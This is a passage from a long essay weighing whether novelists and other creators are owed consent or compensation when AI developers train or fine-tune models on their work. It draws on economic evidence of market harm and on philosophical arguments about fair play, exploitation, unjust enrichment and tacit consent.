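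In Case A the novelist is like one face in a photograph of a full stadium, and in Case D she is like the subject of a portrait. In many places a painter may exhibit a portrait of a famous woman without her permission, but a soap company may not use it on packaging without asking her. Similarly, under the personality argument, the novelist can't forbid the fine-tuning, but she has a consent claim over the use of her name to sell the model or its output, and over any presentation that lets readers think she wrote what the model produced. She would have the same claim against the ghostwriter's publisher. The claim doesn't apply in Case A, where nobody is selling a product as hers or as like hers. In Case D it could cost the developer a good deal, because few people would pay for a model that writes like a novelist the developer can't name.

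## The argument from consequences, and the evidence of harm

The arguments from labour and authorship give the novelist little claim against a developer that buys her books and trains a general model on them. The argument from consequences doesn't depend on her already owning anything. Its defenders would give her the right to refuse training, or charge for it, only if that right would make people better off, mainly because writers would write more and better books. Whether it would is partly a question of fact, and economists have been gathering evidence on it since 2023.

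### Why a state grants a monopoly on words

Suppose the novelist's eleventh book will take a year and require her to turn down $40,000 of other work. Once it exists, another copy of the e-book costs almost nothing to make. If anyone could sell copies, competition would push the price close to zero. Expecting this, she might never start. Copyright lets her charge $8. If 10,000 people buy the book and she keeps $5 a copy, she earns $50,000, more than she gave up. But perhaps another 5,000 people would have paid $2, and they go without, although their copies would have cost almost nothing to make.

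Economists call this the trade-off between incentives and access. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) traces it through American court decisions back to 1834. The United States Constitution lets Congress grant exclusive rights "to promote the progress of science and useful arts". Onward, a British think tank, points out that the full title of Britain's 1710 copyright statute was *An Act for the Encouragement of Learning*. It also quotes Lord Macaulay, who told the House of Commons that authors should be paid, but that monopoly is an evil and ought not to last "a day longer than is necessary".

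Protecting a work burdens other creators as well as readers, because it makes the work harder to build on, and training is one way of building on it. Anyone who justifies a right over training by its consequences therefore has to show that it would lead to enough new work to make up for what it takes away from everyone who uses the models.

### Works that already exist

The novelist needs no further encouragement to write ten books that are already published. The essay *Copyright & AI* makes this point about everything that developers trained on before 2023. Hardly anyone expected generative models to become so good so soon, so nobody stopped drawing or writing because of them, and everyone who posted a story already had enough reason to post it.

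Taken alone, this reasoning would also justify cancelling the copyright in every existing novel, since those novels are already written. But writers would then expect the same treatment for future books and have less reason to write them, just as lenders are wary of a government that has defaulted on its debts. Defenders of copyright therefore argue for protecting old works to encourage new ones. This reply doesn't give the novelist a claim to AI income that she couldn't have counted on in 2015, but it does apply to a writer deciding today whether to start a book.

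Training might discourage that writer because she gets no licence fee and because the model's output competes with her book. For a general model, the fee would probably be too small to affect her decision. ICLE, the law-and-economics centre cited earlier, argues that one work adds so little to a huge corpus that negotiating a licence would cost more than it is worth. If training prevents many future books from being written, it will be because AI takes the income that would have paid for them. So the evidence has to show that creators are losing income to AI and that they are making less work because of it.

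### How to tell whether AI has cost anyone anything

One way to look for harm is to ask workers about it. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) draws on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh. Sixteen said AI was replacing tasks, jobs or demand for people like them, and thirteen of the sixteen used it themselves. A graphic designer said that a logo that used to take three to five days now takes AI fifteen minutes at most. Interviews like these show how a trade is changing, but a freelancer who loses a client seldom knows why. The client may have turned to a chatbot, gone bankrupt or found somebody cheaper.

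Another way is to count jobs before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. This confuses AI with everything else that changed at about the same time, including the end of the pandemic boom in online work. Economists try to remove the confusion with a method called difference-in-differences, which compares work that AI can do with work that it mostly can't:

effect of AI = (change in exposed work) − (change in comparison work)

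Suppose advertisements for writing jobs fall from 100 to 60 while advertisements for camera operators fall from 100 to 85. The method assumes that writing would also have lost 15 without AI, and attributes the other 25 to AI. The estimate is wrong if the two would have fallen by different amounts anyway, or if AI affects the comparison group. For example, clients who save money on writing may spend it on filming, which raises the camera operators' figure and makes the loss to writers look bigger than it is.

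Experiments give better evidence of cause and effect, because researchers decide who sees what, but the participants aren't spending their own money. Economic models show only what follows from their assumptions. Forecasts usually come from organisations with a stake in the answer.

### Blind tests with readers

The best-known experiment is in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025). The researchers paid 28 writers from leading American MFA programmes in creative writing to imitate 50 celebrated authors, among them Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. Three AI models did the same task from the same instructions, which included 20 excerpts from the author's work and a description of the author's style. In a second round, the researchers bought e-books of the complete works of 30 living authors and fine-tuned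 a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's books, leaving out the passages that the writers had been asked to emulate.

The MFA writers and 516 college-educated members of the public then read pairs of passages, one by a person and one by a model, without knowing which was which. For each pair they chose either the better-written passage or the one closer to the author's style.

| AI passage chosen | MFA readers, style | MFA readers, quality | General readers, style | General readers, quality |
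|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models | 29% | 27% | 51% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned models | 74% | 58% | 80% | 70% |

The published results are mostly odds ratios, which look more dramatic than these percentages. The odds ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. A 74% share gives (0.74 ÷ 0.26)², or about 8, and the percentages for the prompted models come from reversing this calculation. Even so, the reversal in preference is large, since expert readers had preferred the human passage nearly three times out of four but preferred the AI passage after fine-tuning.

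For 29 of the 30 authors, readers judging style chose the fine-tuned model's passage more often than the human one, and the models imitated authors with a small body of work about as well as those with a large one. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words with it cost a median of $81 per author. The MFA writers would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length, although the $81 doesn't include the work of turning raw output into a book. A follow-up, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), also found that fine-tuning reversed expert readers' preferences. Many of the writers who learned that they had preferred AI prose decided that the worth of writing must lie in its process and intention.

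The models beat graduate students who were paid $75 a passage to imitate the authors, not the authors themselves. Writing a good page also doesn't show that a model can write a good novel, which has to hold together for several hundred pages. The models date from 2024, so today's prompted models might well do better than those in the first row.

The readers did not know who wrote what, which is more realistic than it sounds. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines 14,419 self-published novels sold on Amazon, none of which disclosed whether it contained AI text.

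### Freelancers, stock pictures and novels

The clearest losses are in routine freelance writing. Demirci and colleagues compared jobs that AI can easily do with more manual ones on an online platform. Advertisements for writing and coding fell by 21% relative to the manual jobs, and those for image creation by 17%, according to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025). *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the evidence, reports a 30% fall for writing alone. The decline has continued on Upwork, where advertisements for content writing fell more than twice as fast as advertisements overall in the two years covered by *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026). Skill may not protect freelancers, since *From Producing to Validating* (2026) cites research in which top-rated freelancers fared no better than the rest.

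The evidence on illustrators is less consistent. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026) reports that one early study of Upwork found no drop in image work, while another found that designers and image editors lost jobs and pay much as writers did. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) found that average prices on a Chinese art platform fell by 64% after a strong image model leaked. A fall in prices doesn't by itself show what artists earned, because customers may order more pictures when each one costs less.

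However, Makridis (2026), in *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI*, compared American artistic occupations that are more and less exposed to language models and found no early collapse in earnings. The results for employment were unclear. The earnings result and the evidence of harm can both be true, because much of Makridis's data covers people on a payroll, and an employer can stop commissioning freelancers long before it cuts salaries. Average earnings also leave out people who have given up the trade.

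The best-designed market study concerns stock images. In December 2022 a large marketplace began to accept AI-made images but kept them out of some markets because of legal worries about brand names. Sellers had to label AI images, and every image cost the same. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) compares the markets that AI images entered with similar markets that excluded them. In the latest figures, from *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026), total sales rose by 82% where the marketplace allowed AI images, while sales of images made without AI fell by 28%. The number of artists working without AI fell by 29%, and their output fell by 15%.

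Some of those artists may have taken up AI instead of leaving. Others may have moved into the protected markets, which would enlarge the comparison group and exaggerate the decline. The estimates also aren't very stable, since the 2025 version put the rise in total sales at 39%. But their direction hasn't changed, and this is the one market where researchers have measured both a loss of sales and a fall in human production.

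The evidence of harm is mixed for books. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues ran the full text of the 14,419 novels in their sample, all published since January 2023, through a program that detects AI writing. In a fifth of the books, the program flagged more than a quarter of the text as AI-written. These books earned only about 11% of the revenue, but their share of sales grew from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by mid-2026. The number of titles selling each quarter grew 19-fold, while revenue grew only 9-fold.

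Those multiples are less alarming than they look, because they count only books published since January 2023 and so start from almost zero. Even if the rate of new releases had stayed constant, the total would have grown thirteenfold by early 2026, whereas it grew 38-fold. It is fairer to compare what each new book earned from advance orders and its first 90 days on sale. For books with no detected AI text, that figure fell between the 2023 and 2025 releases in seven of eight genres. It rose only in fantasy and horror, by 35%, and that was the genre where AI text arrived last and was least common.

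This fits the theory that AI books dilute the market, but Chakrabarty and colleagues call their comparisons associational, and fantasy may have done well in those years for other reasons. Some of the books counted as human may also be AI-written, because an earlier version of the same detector caught only 3% of passages from fine-tuned models in the reader experiment. The researchers expect similar effects in music, where cheap supply also competes for limited attention, but they didn't study it.

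Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, studied Amazon e-books more broadly, looking at both what authors produce and what they sell. Monthly releases tripled between 2022 and late 2025, and more than half of the books released in 2025 contained AI text. But authors who were publishing before language models arrived have kept up their output of books without AI and released more books overall.

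Authors' output can hold steady for some time after earnings per book fall, because a novel published in 2025 may have been started in 2022, and many novelists would write for very little money. But the incentive theory justifies protecting writers' income only as a means to new work. There is fair evidence that income per book is falling, but so far little evidence that established authors are writing less. The evidence that human output has fallen is stronger for stock pictures.

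### Whose books did the damage?

Suppose the novelist's eleventh book sells badly because Amazon is full of AI novels. She can't blame this on the use of her own work, because a model trained without her ten novels would have written nearly the same books. The illustrator who loses commissions to a model trained on none of her pictures is in the same position. Most of the losses in the market studies are of this kind.

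Leaving out all copyrighted books might have made more difference. The market-dilution theory that Judge Chhabria discussed in *Kadrey v. Meta* depends on that larger comparison, but there is little evidence for it. De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, trained Norwegian models with and without protected works. Adding books and newspapers tended to improve the models, while adding fiction seemed to make them worse. A small test in *Stacked from One* (2026) found that models predicted text less well without Books3, a collection of about 191,000 books that has since been withdrawn. Neither study tested whether a model trained without modern novels could write a romance that people would buy, which is what matters for the novelist's sales.

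Fine-tuning is different, and the reader experiment suggests how much an author's own books add. The typical author's fine-tuned model gained 34 percentage points over prompted models on style, and 13 on quality. The gain in style must come largely from the author's own books. The gain in quality might not, because fine-tuning worked partly by removing the clichés that readers dislike in AI prose, and training on another good novelist might remove them too. The experiment didn't test this. So even in Case D, a few of the readers she loses might have gone to a model that had not been trained on her work.

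Some losses blamed on training have a different cause. *Copyright & AI* points out that an AI system that fetches today's newspaper and summarises it can replace a subscription. The system would do the same damage even if its developer had never trained it on a newspaper.

### What users gain, and what a consent rule would cost

Businesses that buy stock pictures have more and somewhat better ones to choose from, and they buy more. Readers of e-books have gained less. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (January 2026 version), Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that AI could eventually raise the benefit readers get from the book market by 25% to 50%. By May the estimate had fallen to between 5% and 10%, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026). The average new book had become worse, and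 readers would have been 13% worse off if the number of releases had stayed the same. But so many more books appeared that the 200th-best release of the month in a category was better than before, though the top hundred were no better.

Books and pictures are only a small part of what people use general models for, so the larger worry is that a consent rule would make those models worse. The most direct evidence comes from Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*. They collected eight terabytes of text that was either out of copyright or licensed for anyone to reuse, including research papers, government documents, open-source code and old books. They then trained two language models on it, each with seven billion weights. The first, trained on a trillion tokens, beat models of the same size and training budget, such as Meta's first Llama, on more than half of the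 tests. It did especially well on code and factual knowledge and worse on everyday common sense, perhaps because its corpus had few personal blogs and hobby pages.

This shows that a developer can build a useful model without taking anyone's work against their wishes, but not that a developer can build the strongest models that way. To train the second model on two trillion tokens, the researchers had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. Qwen3, a slightly larger Chinese model they used for comparison, was trained on 36 trillion tokens and did better on most tests. Other languages have even less openly licensed text. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, 2025) presents the largest openly licensed collection of German text to date, at about 155 billion tokens, less than a sixth of what the smaller English model was trained on.

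A consent rule wouldn't limit developers to openly licensed text, because they could also pay for licences, and many creators would agree. But someone who put a photograph or an article under an open licence in 2010 didn't have AI in mind, as Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge. An opt-out rule would cost developers less than relying on open licences or paying for new ones. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) reports a small loss of performance in models trained only on websites that hadn't asked crawlers to stay away. The researchers could afford only small models, and they warn that the gap may grow as more sites refuse.

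Licensing also has drawbacks. ICLE argues that a developer could never find and bargain with every rights holder on the web, and that a corpus limited to what companies can license would favour the viewpoints of large publishers over those of independent writers. Onward warns that developers would train abroad. It cites a forecast by Julia Willemyns and Pedro Serôdio of the Centre for British Progress that missing out on AI could cost Britain £106–175 billion by 2035, while only £8.3 billion of the creative sector is plausibly at risk. That is an advocate's forecast, and the comparison is lopsided because the first figure assumes Britain loses the benefits of AI, when it would lose only some of them under a rule about training data.

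A consent rule might also do less for creators than they hope. Dai and colleagues model a market in which creators own their data but sell it to one powerful AI company. The company pays too little to motivate the best work. It also prefers typical data to unusual data, so it underpays the most original creators the most, relative to what their work is worth. Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, model a platform that sells creators' pictures alongside output from an AI trained on them. If the platform pays nothing for training, it has to protect a weaker artist's sales, because otherwise she would leave with her data. If it shares the AI revenue, that money is enough to keep her. The platform then raises the price of human work and her sales fall to zero, though she earns more overall than before.

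That second result holds only if she can withdraw her data, which she can't do once a general model has learned from it. Still, the result shows that protecting creators' incomes and protecting human work can require different policies. The essay *ARTificial* (2024) warns, as Craig does, that publishers and other intermediaries may end up with the money.

### A bad policy or a wrong?

Even if the evidence eventually shows that AI training leads writers to earn less and write less, and that readers lose more than they gain, it wouldn't follow that any developer had wronged a novelist whose books it used. If a town builds a bypass in a foolish place and ruins the café on the old road, the owner suffers from the town's mistake, but it would have been the same mistake if the loss had fallen on somebody else. On the simplest version of the argument from consequences, the novelist's loss counts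 exactly as much as an equal loss to an illustrator whose pictures were never used for training. And since copyright exists for the sake of the public, the main victims of a shortage of novels would be readers.

People who take this view of copyright often accept the implication. *Copyright & AI* sets aside whether scraping is immoral and asks only whether it helps or hinders progress. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) draws on the legal scholars Kaplow and Shavell to argue that fairness alone shouldn't govern copyright, because the public's welfare also counts. A legislator can follow this advice without deciding whether anybody has been wronged, but that leaves the novelist's complaint unanswered.

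A rule-based version of the argument from consequences can explain how a creator is wronged. It uses consequences to choose the rules, and then uses the rules to judge what people do. A library lets readers reserve books because reservations make the library more useful to everyone. Once the rule exists, a clerk who gives my reserved book to his friend has wronged me, even if his friend enjoys it more than I would have. Copyright can work the same way. A legislature creates it for the public's benefit, but the right belongs to the author, and someone who pirates her work breaks a duty to her.

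This works best for rules that already exist. It is harder to say what developers owe under a better rule that nobody has adopted. Some philosophers judge an act by the rules that would have the best results if people generally accepted them. But several quite different rules about training, such as a levy on AI companies or a right to opt out, might be about equally good. A developer can hardly have broken its duty to the novelist by failing to guess which rule economists would recommend.

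The lack of a rule excuses a developer when the right rule is in real doubt, but sometimes the right rule is clear, and then the excuse is much weaker. In a town without parking rules, a driver who parks on the left side of the street wrongs nobody, even if the council later requires everyone to park on the right. But a driver who blocks the fire station doors can't use the same defence, because a sensible code could hardly allow it.

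### The four cases judged by results

The novelist in Case A has no claim to consent or compensation. Her ten books made no noticeable difference to the model, and a small fee for them wouldn't affect whether she writes an eleventh. AI may well be reducing what she earns, which could justify public support for writers or a general levy on developers. But it is still unclear whether a consent rule for general models would do more good than harm, so a developer that trains on purchased books today breaks no rule she can hold it to.

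In Case B the rule exists and the reasons for it are strong. Sales fund new novels, and a company that can afford millions of books should pay for them. The developer wronged the novelist when it pirated her work. She should also get more than the cover price, because a developer that had to pay only that much when caught would have no reason to buy the books in the first place.

The writer in Case C posted her stories for readers, not money, so losing readers might discourage her even though losing a fee wouldn't. Traffic to Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions for free, fell sharply once people could ask a chatbot instead, according to Dai and colleagues. If the same thing happened to fiction, writers might stop posting stories or restrict access to them, and the public would no longer be able to read them for free. This is a good reason to require developers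 to respect notices refusing AI training, especially as the burden seems modest. However, countries have adopted different rules, and the evidence is still new. Where there is no such requirement, or she posted no notice, the argument gives her no claim.

Her claim is strongest in Case D, where the other accounts of intellectual property gave her little beyond control over her name. The harm depends on her own books, and the reader experiment suggests that it could be serious. A consent rule would impose little burden, because the developer has to ask only one person, and if she refuses, the public loses one imitation rather than a general model. Liang and Lu's economic model supports treating the cases differently. In it, copyright improves welfare when developers train small models on works whose owners they can identify and pay, but its effect is unclear for models trained on the whole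 web.

The main objection is that competition makes artists better. *Copyright & AI* argues that an artist whose style can be imitated by a machine should invent a new one. That is reasonable when imitators take years to learn, since she can earn a living from the old style while she works on the next. It is much less reasonable when anyone can copy the new style for about $81 as soon as her book is on sale. This difference also explains why a rule could stop the developer and leave the ghostwriter alone. He needs months to produce each book, so he takes far fewer of her readers, and banning people from learning a style would do great damage to literature.

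The novelist in Case D has a consent claim against a developer that fine-tunes a model on her books alone to compete with her, even if no existing rule requires the developer to ask. If she could be wronged only under rules already in force, she would have a strong case for a new law and perhaps nothing more. But the developer knows whose readers it is after and could easily ask her, so the lack of a rule is a poor excuse, much as it would be for parking across a fire station's doors. Her claim, like copyright, should last only as long as it helps to get new books written.

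## Fairness without ownership: free-riding, exploitation and enrichment

Many creators are angry that companies have, as they see it, built valuable products out of their work and given them nothing. They would think this unfair even if people went on writing as many novels as ever, so a right that lasts only while it helps to get books written would not address their complaint. Nor does the complaint depend on their owning anything beyond the copyright they already have. In the same way, a man who accepts drinks all evening and leaves before his turn to buy a round has treated his friends unfairly, even though he has stolen nothing from them.

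### Fair play and the village well

In 1955 H. L. A. Hart stated the principle behind complaints like this. When people restrict their freedom by following the rules of a joint enterprise, those who benefit from their restraint owe them the same restraint in return. John Rawls called this the duty of fair play and held that it binds people only if the arrangement is just and they have voluntarily accepted its benefits. Someone who rides a tram without a ticket breaks this duty even though carrying him costs almost nothing, because the tram runs only because the other passengers pay.

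Robert Nozick objected that the principle would let people impose obligations on others. Suppose your neighbours set up a public address system and take turns running it for a day, playing records and telling stories. You enjoy listening from your window for months, and then your turn comes. Nozick thought you had no duty to take it, because you never agreed to take part. He also thought nobody may hand you a book you didn't ask for and then demand payment.

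The philosopher A. John Simmons argued in 1979 that some people take a benefit rather than merely receive it. He imagined a man who refuses to help his neighbours dig a well, then goes there at night to draw water. The man can't complain that his neighbours forced the water on him.

AI developers, like the man at the well, seek out the benefit they take. A crawler has to visit a website to take anything from it, and Anthropic hired someone to obtain all the books in the world. Nozick's objection applies better to the people who use the models, many of whom found a chatbot in their search results without asking for one.

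But fair play requires a beneficiary to take on only the burdens that others have accepted. Writers and readers pay for copies, don't reprint each other's books, and say whose words they are quoting, but they don't pay for what they learn. The young writer has done his share, and so, it seems, has a developer that bought its copies.

Creators can reply that the custom of free learning developed around human learners. Suppose a village lets everyone use its well for free because each household takes only a bucket or two and sometimes helps with repairs. A bottling company then arrives with a pump and sells the water in the next town. The company has broken no rule, and the well may never run dry, but the villagers can still fairly ask it to help with the upkeep because they made the rule for households with buckets. Developers apply similar reasoning when others learn from them. OpenAI's terms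 of use, for example, have long forbidden customers to use its output to develop competing models.

I think this is the best argument that a developer owes creators something even after buying their books. However, the company would owe its contribution to the village as a whole. A man who once spent an afternoon digging couldn't bill the company himself, let alone switch off the pump.

### Exploitation without a bargain

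In *Exploitation* (1996), Alan Wertheimer defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them, which needn't leave them worse off. A captain who finds a man adrift and demands half his savings to rescue him exploits him, even though the man is better off than if no ship had come. So a developer that trains AI on a novelist's books can't answer a charge of exploitation by pointing out that she still has them and sells as many as before.

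Exploitation doesn't require unfair terms like the captain's, so the developer in Case A could have exploited the novelist without offering her any terms. Somebody who films a stranger's breakdown in the street and sells the film exploits him by profiting from his inability to protect himself. Creators are exposed in a milder way. A novelist has to publish her work to earn a living from it, and after that she can't see who copies it into a corpus. Artists who depend on social media do face a bargain a little like the captain's. Bozenhard points out that they must either let a platform train on their pictures or give up the audience it brings them.

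The young writer also benefits from the novelist's need to publish. But he takes no unfair advantage of it, because he has to publish too, and she can then learn from his work on the same terms.

How unfair the developer's advantage is depends on what fair terms would have been. Fair terms would have given one novelist in a general corpus very little, because nearly every writer's works could be removed individually with almost no loss in the model's value. These individual losses add up to a small number, but removing every living writer's works at once might lower the value a good deal. A developer that deals with writers one at a time, or ignores them one at a time, gets this larger value while paying at most the small amounts, which is the same problem that led factory workers to form unions.

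So the charge of exploitation is more convincing when creators make it together, but it doesn't entitle them to everything they could extract collectively. If all the farmers around a besieged town agreed on a price for bread, they could charge almost anything, and it wouldn't be a fair price. Kandpal and colleagues also trained useful models on openly licensed text, which shows that developers could do a fair amount without the creators who object. Fair terms lie somewhere between nothing and the most a united group could demand.

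Verso Books' *Labor Not Property* urges artists to press their claims as workers rather than owners. The difference matters in music. Universal, Sony and Warner, which control about 70% of the global market, sued the music generators Suno and Udio in June 2024 over the use of their recordings. A session drummer who signed away her rights decades ago has no copyright to sue over. Yet the models may have learned from her playing, and if the companies took unfair advantage of anyone's work, they took advantage of hers.

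*The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) suggests that mimicry sharpens worries about exploitation by making the connection to the original workers more obvious. This helps explain why illustrators protested early. But a model trained on a drummer's playing would take just as much advantage of her if it sounded nothing like her.

### The doctor and the security cameras

The law has a doctrine for gains that nobody stole but that it would be unfair to keep for nothing. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan (2025), in *Generative AI Training as Unjust Enrichment*, apply it to AI. A claimant has to show three things:

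1. The defendant gained something.
2. The gain came at the claimant's expense.
3. It would be unjust to keep the gain without paying.

The main example is a doctor, Alice, who treats Bob after he faints in the street. Bob has done nothing wrong and agreed to nothing, but he must pay the normal fee, even if the treatment fails. By contrast, a homeowner who installs security cameras can't charge his neighbours, although burglars may now avoid their houses too. He knew they would benefit and went ahead without asking for money, so the law treats him as having waived payment. Alice didn't waive payment, because she had no time to negotiate.

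Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan think creators are in the doctor's position. Someone who published a novel before anyone expected generative AI can't have waived payment for its use in training, and it is unrealistic to suppose that writers would supply for free the knowledge needed to replace them. But they assume that creators do waive payment from people who learn from their work or find inspiration in it, and the claim passes the human-learning test only because of that assumption.

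The developer's gain is easy to show. Li and Lee (2026), in *Unjust enrichment as a remedy for AI's unauthorised use of protected data*, count the licence fees a developer saves as a gain, so even a company that loses money has gained. It is much harder to show that the gain came at creators' expense. They identify two economic losses, the fees that creators could have charged and the sales they lose to competing output.

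The argument from lost fees is circular. A man who listens to a concert through an open window costs the pianist the price of a ticket only if he had a duty to buy one. Likewise, a novelist lost a licence fee only if the developer owed her one, which is what she is trying to prove. Lost sales are a real loss, but she would have lost nearly all of the same sales to a general model trained without her books.

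The doctor doesn't face this problem, because she spent time on Bob that she could have spent on another patient. The novelist spent no time on the developer and would have written the same books even if AI had never existed, just as the homeowner would have installed his cameras even without neighbours.

Waiver also can't fully explain why the neighbours owe him nothing. Suppose that ten years later an insurer starts giving a discount to every house near a camera. He couldn't have foreseen the discount, so he can't have waived a share of it, but his neighbours still don't owe him a share. An unforeseen benefit doesn't create a debt just because it was unforeseen. The argument that creators couldn't have foreseen AI would also grow weaker over time, since anyone who publishes a novel today knows about it.

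Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan see a practical advantage in the doctor's fee. Bob pays for the treatment whether or not he recovers, so creators paid on the same basis wouldn't have to prove that a particular work helped the model. Courts would find that almost impossible to determine. But if the payment doesn't depend on what the novelist's books did for the model, it is hard to see why she should get it and a writer whose books the developer happened to leave out should not.

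American courts have treated such claims differently depending on what the plaintiff alleged. Federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that protect essentially the same rights, so a court dismissed the publisher Ziff Davis's enrichment claim against OpenAI, as Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) reports. In March 2026 another federal judge sent a claim by Reddit, the discussion site, against Anthropic back to a state court. Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted* (2026) reports that Reddit had alleged more than unpaid use, accusing Anthropic of getting round technical safeguards and misrepresenting its compliance with the site's rules. The judge didn't decide whether Anthropic owed anything. If it does, it would be somewhat odd for Reddit to collect the money, because Reddit's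 users wrote the posts.

Li and Lee note that English law is more flexible and allows a claim for unjust enrichment alongside one for copyright infringement. That removes a procedural obstacle, but an English novelist would still have to show that the developer gained at her expense.

### Weavers and illustrators

Shoemaker compares displaced artists to hand weavers and sees no reason to give the artists special protection just because copyright covers their products. He likens their complaint to a general socialist objection to market competition, which might be right but isn't about copying.

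The developer of an image generator uses pictures by the people the generator may put out of work, whereas a mill owner bought yarn from spinners, not from the weavers whom the looms replaced. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* asks whether creators will share in the value that their works help to produce.

The contrast between generative AI and the power loom is less clear than it sounds, because the loom repeats motions that generations of weavers worked out by hand. In a sense, its makers used the weavers' skill too. If illustrators deserve a share because their skill survives in the machine, perhaps the weavers also deserved one, and the fact that nobody paid them doesn't show otherwise.

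Supplying training material gives a displaced creator some additional claim. Suppose two illustrators lose all their commissions in the same year, and only one of them has pictures in the corpus. They have the same need and the same claim to help, but the one whose pictures the developer used can add that she helped to build her replacement. A firm that asks a clerk to train her successor pays her for those weeks, on top of any redundancy money she and her colleagues receive. But the extra wages cover the training, not the lost career, and for one illustrator among millions the equivalent would be pennies. Paying for the contribution may not slow the displacement, and in the model by Luo and colleagues it can speed it up.

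Goetze's appeal to Rawls, who held that inequalities must benefit the people who have least, offers another way to defend the illustrators. But in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls applied this principle to a society's basic institutions, such as its tax system, not to single products. The principle also concerns the worst-off in general, including many illustrators but also the owner of a failing café who could never have afforded an illustrator and can now make her own menu with AI.

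ScreenHub's article *GenAI and artists* adds that talent is an unearned advantage, like good looks. Rawls also thought talent was unearned. If artists don't deserve their talent, they can hardly claim that justice guarantees them everything it used to earn. The same reasoning applies to developers, because being able to raise billions of dollars in the right decade is also largely luck. On Rawls's view, a government should arrange taxes and public spending so that the gains from AI reach the people who have least, whether or not their work was in a training corpus. An illustrator who loses her living has a strong claim to that support, but she has it as a citizen and mainly against her government.

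### A share of the gain, but no veto

Creators can be owed something as a group even though they have no membership list, officers or bank account. Suppose paint makers secretly fix their prices, so that every painter in the country pays a few pence too much. The makers have wronged each painter, even though the painters have never organised. Since sending a refund would cost more than the refund itself, a court might reasonably order the makers to fund something that benefits painters generally. Likewise, if developers owe creators a contribution, an individual novelist has a share in the claim, though it is too small to be worth much on its own.

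This also explains why fairness supports payment rather than a power to forbid training. The man who left the pub early can make up for it by buying the next round, and his friends never had a right to stop him drinking beer. A veto would go beyond correcting the unfairness, and it would let a single creator block an arrangement that the rest were happy with.

Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan reach the same result through a distinction that Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed drew in 1972. A property rule lets others take a thing only at a price the owner agrees to, while a liability rule lets them take it at a price that a court or another public body sets. Liability rules work better when bargaining would cost too much, as it would with millions of authors. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan would have courts estimate the fee that both sides would have accepted, which by definition lets training continue.

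That reasoning suits creators who mainly want to be paid, but not a pacifist who wouldn't have let an army use her books at any price. It would only give her a fee for a use she would have refused. If she has a right to refuse, it has to come from something other than the unfairness of the developer's gain.

### What fairness gives the novelist

In Case A the novelist has no claim to consent and no individual claim to compensation worth pursuing. She shares in a modest claim that creators hold together, because the developer is like the bottling company at the village well. The lack of a fund to pay into doesn't fully excuse the developer. Rawls thought people have a duty to help bring about fair arrangements when doing so isn't much of a burden. A developer could support a scheme for paying creators, and a developer that lobbies to prevent any such scheme treats creators unfairly.

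In Case B, the developer is like a tram passenger without a ticket. Other readers pay for books, and the developer benefited from what their payments sustain without contributing its share. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan would call a gain from theft wrongful and not merely unjust, and the law can strip wrongdoers of their profits. But by pirating the novelist's work, the developer saved only the price of ten books and the trouble of buying them. In fairness, she therefore has a claim to roughly that amount in compensation.

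Case C resembles the security cameras, because the novelist gave her stories away knowing that strangers would benefit. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan would presume that amateurs waive payment more readily than professionals, which leaves a working novelist's free stories somewhere in between. They draw the line by what people expected to earn, not what they contributed, so they would exclude an amateur whose stories were just as useful to the developer. I would give both the novelist and the amateur a share in the common claim, but no individual claim.

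In Case D she has a compensation claim of her own. Her books account for most of what the fine-tuned model adds to the general one, and the sales it takes come largely from her readers, so the claim that the developer gains at her expense isn't circular. The developer also takes advantage of the fact that she can't stop it. Her books supplied part of what it would otherwise have had to pay a trained writer for. The general model supplied the rest, so the other creators whose work trained that model have a small claim too.

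A publisher that hires a ghostwriter to imitate the author owes her much less than the developer does, if anything, because it pays him for months of work and his labour accounts for most of the result. The usual excuse for not negotiating is that there are too many authors to ask, but the developer had only one to ask and should have made her an offer before it started. If she had refused every offer, fairness alone would not have obliged it to stop, though the effect on her future books might have.

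## What creators agreed to, and what would count as asking

A developer might say it didn't need to ask the novelist because she agreed when she published. She put her books in shops and her stories on the open web, knowing that strangers would use them in ways she couldn't foresee. The technology writer John Gruber takes a similar view of public web pages, and thinks it fair for developers to collect them unless the owner opts out. Mantia (2024) replied in *Training AI* that the "public" in "public web" means free to access, not free to use.

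### Silence as agreement

Locke thought that anyone who merely travels on a country's roads tacitly consents to obey its government. David Hume answered that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep doesn't consent to the captain's rule by staying, since he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

Silence can be real agreement. If a committee chair proposes meeting on Tuesday, asks for objections and hears none, the members have agreed to Tuesday. The philosopher A. John Simmons argues that silence counts as agreement only if people know they are being asked to agree, have reasonable time and a simple way to object, and wouldn't be seriously harmed by objecting.

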